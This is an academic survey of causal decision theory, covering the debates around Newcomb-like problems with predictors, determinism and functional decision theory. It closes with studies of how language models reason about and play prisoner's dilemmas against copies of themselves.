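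Lewis's formula uses the agent's unconditional credences but does not specify when in her deliberation to take them. Skyrms's model of deliberation fills this gap. The agent shifts credence towards acts whose U is above the current average, updates her credences in the dependency hypotheses, and repeats this until her credences stop changing. The traveller ends up with a credence of one half in going to each city, where U is 5 for both.

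A tie seems acceptable in Death in Damascus because the two cities are alike. Andy Egan's Psychopath Button case (2007) lacks this symmetry. Paul can press a button that would kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but would much rather live in a world with them than die. He doubts that he is a psychopath, but is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Egan thinks that CDT recommends pressing and that pressing is plainly irrational.

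Some invented numbers show why. Let not pressing be worth 0, and let pressing be worth 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −90 if he is. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.91 if he presses and 0.01 if he doesn't. If he starts out 5% confident that he will press, his overall credence that he is a psychopath is 0.055, and

U(press) = 0.945 · 10 − 0.055 · 90 = 4.5

V(press) = 0.09 · 10 − 0.91 · 90 = −81

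James Joyce replied in 2012 that Paul should not act on the first of these figures. Finding that he is inclined to press gives Paul evidence about what pressing would cause, and CDT should use the credences he has after considering all such evidence. As he becomes more confident that he will press, he becomes more confident that he is a psychopath. When he is 10% confident that he will press, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.1, and U is 0 for both acts. If he were any more confident of pressing, not pressing would be better. His deliberation therefore stops at 10%, and Joyce holds that he may then do either.

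This shows, without changing Lewis's formula, that CDT need not recommend pressing. But it doesn't support Egan's intuition that pressing would be wrong, so readers who share that intuition will still find CDT too permissive.

Using the credences an agent has when deliberation ends makes the advice stable, but a game in Gallow's dialogue shows that it doesn't make U a good forecast of what she will win. A predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind whichever of two doors he thinks the player won't choose. When her deliberation ends, the player thinks the money is equally likely to be behind either door, so U is $50 for each. But she wins only 20% of the time whichever door she picks, so her winnings average $20. Both theories let her choose either door, so the difference doesn't matter if she has to play. It would matter if she could pay $30 to enter. Her causal calculation would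 favor paying the fee, yet she would lose an average of $10 a round.

### Betting on the past

The objections so far involve predictors. Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* instead uses determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. In his example, Suzie believes in determinism but also that she acts freely. She must choose between two bets on a proposition P, which says that the state of the world in the distant past and the actual laws together determine that she now takes Bet 2.

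| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

If she takes Bet 1, the past did not determine that she would take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out before she chooses.

CDT nevertheless recommends Bet 1. P is about the state of the world millions of years ago, which she can't affect, so P and its negation serve as the dependency hypotheses. If q is her credence in P, then

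U(Bet 1) = 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1

U(Bet 2) = q − 10 · (1 − q) = 11q − 10

Bet 1 comes out $9 better whatever q is. The calculation gives weight to winning $10 on Bet 1, although Suzie is certain that this won't happen. It does so because, on Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if Suzie had acted differently, the past would have been the same until shortly before her act, when a small violation of the actual laws would have occurred. So if P is true, it would still have been true had she taken Bet 1, and she would have won $10.

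The bets have the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where many philosophers accept CDT's advice. But Ahmed reports that everyone he asked, in seminars and pubs, preferred Bet 2. The causalists among them denied that CDT recommends Bet 1. The case also requires only an agent who believes in determinism, as many sensible people do, rather than a magical predictor.

Some causalists, including Joyce, reply that this is not a genuine decision, because each hypothesis about the past leaves only one act possible. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, object that agents in such cases still need advice. In one of their examples, the past is either in state P, which determines that the agent takes the second option, or in state Q or R, each of which determines that she takes the first. The first option is worth −100 if Q is true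 and 200 if R is true. The second is worth 100 if P is true, and every other combination is worth 0. Barbara is practically certain of Q, and Ian is practically certain of R. It seems clear that Barbara should take the second option and Ian the first, but on the "no decision" view there is no advice to give either of them.

Their own repair, Selective Causal Decision Theory, keeps Lewis's dependency hypotheses but changes how the agent uses them. She first excludes every combination of an act and a hypothesis that she is certain would break the laws of nature. For each act, she then scales up her credences in the remaining hypotheses so that they add up to 1, and calculates U as before. This leaves only the hypothesis that P is false for Bet 1, making it worth −$1, and only the hypothesis that P is true for Bet 2, making it worth $1, so she takes Bet 2. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, the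 predictor could have been wrong without breaking any law, so she excludes nothing and takes both boxes.

The adjusted credences look suspiciously like the conditional credences that EDT uses. Sandgren and Williamson answer that the agent discards an outcome because it is futile to try to break the laws, not because of what her act would indicate. A harder question, which they leave open, is what she should do if she is only 99% certain that an outcome would break the laws. If she may discard only what she is certain is impossible, a tiny doubt switches her from Bet 2 back to Bet 1. If a high credence is enough, any threshold looks arbitrary.

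They also set aside thoroughly chancy laws, for which Ahmed has a version of his argument. The first option pays $3 if a proposition Q about the past is true and loses $1 if Q is false. The second pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if Q is false. The laws give the agent a 20% chance of winning if she takes the first option and an 80% chance if she takes the second. CDT recommends the first because it is $2 better whether or not Q is true, but it loses 20 cents on average, while the second gains 20 cents. No outcome here breaks a law, so the repair doesn't apply. A causalist may not mind, because this is very close to an ordinary Newcomb problem with a fallible predictor, where she already accepts ending up poorer.

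### Betting on the laws

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, argues that the trouble goes beyond any one formula. He considers two problems in which an agent chooses whether to raise her hand. Her credences are the same in both, and her credence in D, the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold, is above one half. In the first problem, raising her hand affirms D and keeping it down denies D, and she cares only about being right. It seems obvious that she should raise it. In the second, she very much wants H to be true, where H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that she raises her hand. She would also slightly prefer not to raise it. Since she can't affect H, this is a Newcomb problem, and a causalist should say that she should keep her hand down.

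Elga proves that no theory can give both answers if it calculates an option's value by averaging over worlds, weighted by their probability on the supposition that the agent takes that option. The proof applies to EDT and most versions of CDT. The table lists the probabilities under each supposition.

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
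| Suppose she doesn't | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because H and D together entail that she raises her hand, and D without H entails that she doesn't. The theory recommends affirming D in the first problem only if a is greater than d + f. For it to recommend keeping her hand down in the second, however slight her preference for doing so is compared with her wish for H, a + b must be no greater than d. But then a is no greater than d, so it cannot be greater than d + f.

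Elga mentions that the theory might escape the objection by letting the kind of supposition vary with the decision. Lewis's practical dependency hypotheses might seem to suit this, since they cover only what the agent cares about, and she cares about D in the first problem and H in the second. But Elga worries about decisions that combine the two problems, where it is unclear what she should hold fixed.

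In reply to the first problem, Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, defend using D and its negation as the dependency hypotheses. If being right is worth 1 and her credence in D is 0.9, then U is 0.9 for affirming D and 0.1 for denying it. Lewis's account of counterfactuals conflicts with this, because it implies that if D is true and she affirms it, then D would have been false if she had denied it. They suggest either adding impossible worlds, in which she acts differently while the past and the laws stay the same, or reading the bet as being about the laws of the actual world, which are the same whatever she might have done. Both repairs keep Lewis's formula, but the first gives up part of his account of counterfactuals and the second reinterprets the bet.

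Fusco instead argues that the agent's credences differ between the two problems by the time she acts, because the prizes change them as she deliberates. In her example, a woman in Hoboken can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he expected her to go. She begins 75% confident that she will stay and that he predicted this, so U is $7.50 for staying and $3.75 for going. On Skyrms's model, she becomes surer that she will stay, and she does. In a separate problem, she starts with the same credences, but a predictor has put $20 in her bank account if he expected her to stay, and there is $5 for her in Secaucus in any case. Going is $5 better whatever he predicted, so she becomes surer that she will go and that he predicted it, and she goes.

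Elga's proof rules out making both choices with a single set of final credences. Fusco argues that an agent can still make both after starting from the same credences. If she faces both of Elga's problems at once, their payoffs add up, and keeping her hand down may no longer be better in every case. If it isn't, CDT doesn't have to recommend it.

This is a good answer to Elga, at least for those who accept that the prizes on offer can change what an agent should believe about the past. It does not help with Ahmed's bets. Bet 1 is $9 better at every value of q, so deliberation will never lead Suzie to Bet 2. A follower of Lewis must either tell her to take the certain loss or restrict the outcomes that count, as Sandgren and Williamson do.

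## What does the theory tell AI agents that can be copied or predicted?

Ahmed's bets concern strange propositions about the distant past, but followers of CDT can also foresee doing badly in a more ordinary situation, which Lewis described in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). Two prisoners sit in separate cells. Each may take $1,000 or leave it, and each also gets $1,000,000 if the other leaves their $1,000. They care only about their own money.

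| | The other leaves the thousand | The other takes the thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the thousand | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take the thousand | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction. Neither prisoner can influence the other, so U is $1,000 higher for taking the thousand than for leaving it, whatever each expects the other to do. If both follow CDT, each gets $1,000, although each would have got a million if both had left the thousand.

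Nobody in this story predicts anything, but Lewis thinks Newcomb's problem doesn't need a predictor. It needs only some process, outside the agent's influence, whose result tends to match her choice. The process may run before, during or after the choice. For Lewis, the ideal process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and watching what it does. The other prisoner is only a rough replica, but that is enough because, as in Newcomb's problem, EDT favours leaving the thousand even when the match is only slightly better than chance.

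A replica of a computer program can be exact. Anyone who has the program's code can read it, copy it and run it in advance, which is why AI researchers began studying the case. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that many AI agents already run on the same few models, so two agents that meet may use the same model to decide.

Suppose two copies of one deterministic program play Lewis's game with the same input. They must make the same choice, so either both get a million or both get a thousand. A program that follows CDT takes the thousand, even if it knows all this. If a predictor had run the program in advance, the program might be unable to tell whether it was in that run or the real one, and Neal's argument about simulated people could then give it a causal reason to leave the thousand. The two copies in Lewis's game have no such reason,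 because neither run influences the other.

### Choosing an output instead of an act

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, blame this result on Lewis's dependency hypotheses, which they call "impoverished". The hypotheses cover only what depends causally on the agent's act. But two calculators of the same make give the same answer to the same sum because they compute the same function, even though neither affects the other. Soares and Levinstein think a program's choice is tied to its copy's choice in the same way. They call this tie "subjunctive dependence" and think a rational agent should take it into account.

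Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) also defend in *Functional Decision Theory*, calculates much as Lewis does, but its dependency hypotheses specify what would happen if the agent's decision procedure, given its present input, produced each possible output. The agent weights the values of the outcomes by its credences in these hypotheses and chooses the output with the highest total. Soares and Levinstein represent this with a graph whose arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it. Under CDT, the agent imagines setting the variable for its own act, which changes only what depends on that act. Under FDT, it imagines setting the output of its procedure, which has arrows to both its own act and its copy's act.

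In Lewis's game, a follower of CDT considers two hypotheses: that the copy leaves the thousand whatever the agent does, and that the copy takes it whatever the agent does. Taking is $1,000 better on both. A follower of FDT who is certain of facing a copy has only one hypothesis to consider, that the copy does whatever the procedure outputs. Leaving is then worth $1,000,000 and taking is worth $1,000. If the agent instead has credence r that the other player runs its procedure, and otherwise regards the other's choice as independent, the advantage of leaving is

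999,000 · r − 1,000 · (1 − r)

which is positive once r is above 0.001.

In Soares and Levinstein's version of Death in Damascus, the traveller is already in Damascus, values her life at $1,000, and would have to pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death perfectly predicts which city she will choose and meets her there. If she follows CDT and deliberates as Skyrms describes, her credence that she will stay settles at 0.5005, so almost half the time she pays a dollar to die in Aleppo. If she follows FDT, she treats Death's prediction as depending on the output of her decision procedure. She concludes that Death would meet her in either city, so she stays and keeps the dollar.

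In a case devised by Ahmed, fleeing is free, and for $1 she can let a truly random coin choose the city. Death can't predict the coin, so it gives her an even chance of survival. When her causal deliberation ends, she values each city at $500 and the coin at $499, so she turns the coin down and dies. Under FDT, each city is worth nothing and the coin is still worth $499, so FDT favours buying the coin, as does EDT.

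FDT and EDT differ on how to respond to a blackmail letter. A woman hears that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, writes to her only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay. Once the letter arrives, paying indicates a loss of $1,000 and refusing indicates a loss of $1,000,000, so EDT recommends paying. But her decision procedure affects only whether she gets the letter, not whether she has termites, so FDT recommends refusing, as CDT does.

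### The causalist reply

A causalist can answer much as Lewis answered the one-boxers: neither copy had any influence over whether it got the million.

Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, also doubts that followers of FDT do better. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he observes that the answer depends on what one compares. Among agents who have already received a blackmail threat that they could end by paying $1, those who follow CDT pay and escape ruin, while those who follow FDT refuse. FDT looks better if we compare whole lives, because blackmailers tend not to threaten people who are known not to pay. An engineer deciding what kind of agent to build would care about that second comparison, but even then the answer depends on the environment, since someone might set out to punish followers of FDT.

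Schwarz thinks an engineer could get cooperation more simply by changing what agents care about. Suppose each copy in Lewis's game values the other copy's money as much as its own. Leaving the thousand costs it $1,000 and gives the other copy $1 million, so U is $999,000 higher for leaving it, whatever the other copy does. Copies that work towards one user's goal may already be in this position. This is a good practical answer, but it changes the problem, because Lewis's prisoners care only about themselves. It also doesn't help an agent in the original Newcomb problem, who would still take both boxes. Schwarz accepts this because he thinks such situations almost never arise.

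MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a choice in which FDT seems to give terrible advice. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying the agent would take the right box. FDT recommends the left box, because if the agent's procedure output "left", the simulation would almost certainly have output "left" too, and there would be no bomb. CDT and EDT recommend taking the right box and paying the $100.

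An agent choosing a policy before the prediction might well accept a one in a trillion trillion risk of death to save $100, but MacAskill's agent can see the bomb. The disagreement is about whether to judge a choice by the situation the agent knows she is in or by how the procedure behind it performs across all the situations where it might be used. Lewis's theory uses the first standard, which is hard to fault here, though the same standard costs the copies their million.

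MacAskill also argues that FDT often fails to recommend one-boxing. If a predictor relies on a statistic, such as that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and runs nothing like the agent's procedure, FDT treats the correlation as irrelevant and recommends taking both boxes. He also thinks there is not always a fact about whether two machines run the same procedure. A foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one, may be computing something different or only using another notation. This problem is less worrying for two copies of the same code on the same kind of machine, but many predictors would fall between that case and the Scottish one.

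### If a fixed program had given a different output

The copies case raises another difficulty, because FDT requires the agent to work out what would happen if a mathematically false claim were true. What a program outputs on a given input is a mathematical fact. If it outputs "take", then the claim that it outputs "leave" on that input is false in the same way that 2 + 2 = 5 is false. *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* illustrates the problem with a robot that knows its own source code. The robot takes action X, then simulates the code and finds that it outputs X. It is hard to say what would have happened if the same code had output Y.

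Mathematicians suppose falsehoods in proofs by contradiction, but Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If the supposition works this way here, supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing implies both that the closed box is empty and that it contains a million. This gives the agent no reason to prefer either option.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, published on the forum LessWrong in October, jessicata (2026) argues that the problem is philosophical as well as technical. In mathematical theories strong enough to prove what any halting program outputs, supposing a different output contradicts a theorem. More ambitiously, jessicata concludes that the kind of counterfactuals FDT needs do not exist, which would make FDT ill-defined.

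Soares and Levinstein admit that they have no full theory of such suppositions, but they think that under any correct theory, two instances of the same function would change together. This is a natural assumption about exact copies, and it is all that Lewis's game requires, but nobody has produced such a theory.

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek suggests a way around the difficulty, although he is a causalist. Most people don't know what procedure they use to make decisions. They can ask what would happen if their procedure, whichever it is, recommended taking one box. This could have been true, since they might have used a different procedure. Kocurek thinks this reading gives FDT's usual verdicts without supposing anything impossible. But it may not be available to an AI agent that is certain of its own code, which is the kind of agent FDT's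 developers had in mind. For these agents, he proposes treating the supposition as a change in what the words mean, and leaves open which changes are reasonable.

FDT is also unclear about copies whose inputs differ slightly. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical agents who may each pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1 million. If the agents can't tell themselves apart, either all of them volunteer or none do, so none should. If each agent has a serial number, a rule such as "only number 1 volunteers" is worth about $999,000 to an agent who doesn't yet know its number. A version of FDT that selects whole policies favours such a rule, but many are equally good, and the agents need a way to settle on the same one. A version that selects single acts probably treats differently numbered agents as independent, as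 CDT does, so nobody volunteers.

### What language models say and do

Nobody writes a decision theory into a language model, so researchers have to study models' answers to questions about decision theory and the choices they make. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues compiled a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems for this purpose. It includes 130 questions about attitudes, and researchers can score each answer as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. Kundu and colleagues report that Oesterheld's team found that more capable models were more favourable to EDT, and that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

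Models favor FDT even more often when they can name any theory. In the tests in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 of its answers. A model might give this answer to a philosophical question without following FDT in a game.

Kundu and colleagues tested choices directly. They had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score, the models behaved very differently from one another:

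| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From never at 0% to always at 100%, becoming complete at a score between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |

GPT 5.4 mini chose as CDT recommends, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. The six models in the top row chose roughly as EDT recommends if the score is read as the probability that the other player makes the same choice. In their written reasoning, they mostly appealed to their own payoff and showed little concern for the other player's. FDT could also recommend cooperating if the score indicated a shared procedure, so the experiment doesn't show whether these models were closer to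 EDT or FDT.

Some of the cooperation is hard to justify on any theory. The researchers also told five of the models which test the score came from, and included coin tosses and die rolls as controls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated those control scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. If a score is no evidence about how the other player will choose, EDT and FDT give no more reason to cooperate than CDT does. Claude Haiku 4.5 had stopped cooperating at high scores, but it kept cooperating when the prompt named a source, so its earlier choices may reflect the wording more than a settled principle.

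The Kimi experiment shows that training a model's choices can change its stated views. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on dilemmas against copies of itself. Two cooperators got 1 point each, two defectors got 0, and a lone defector got 2 while the cooperator lost 1. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and graded each answer by its average score against the others. If a share p of the others cooperate, then

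score for cooperating = p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

score for defecting = p · 2 + (1 − p) · 0 = 2p

Defecting always scores one point more than cooperating, so training reinforced it. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory. On the attitude questions, 24 answers changed from fitting only EDT to fitting only CDT, and two changed the other way.

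Whether Kimi expressed its new view depended on how the researchers asked. Kimi never agreed before training that cooperating with a twin was irrational, but it agreed in 18 of 20 answers afterwards. It never agreed, before or after training, that LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in this dilemma, even though most of the forum's users favour cooperating.

The change is not evidence that CDT is correct. The grading rule compared cooperating with defecting while holding the other answers fixed, which is the comparison Lewis recommends and his opponents reject. If the researchers had graded each answer by the two players' combined points, cooperating would always have scored one point more than defecting, and training would have reinforced cooperating instead.
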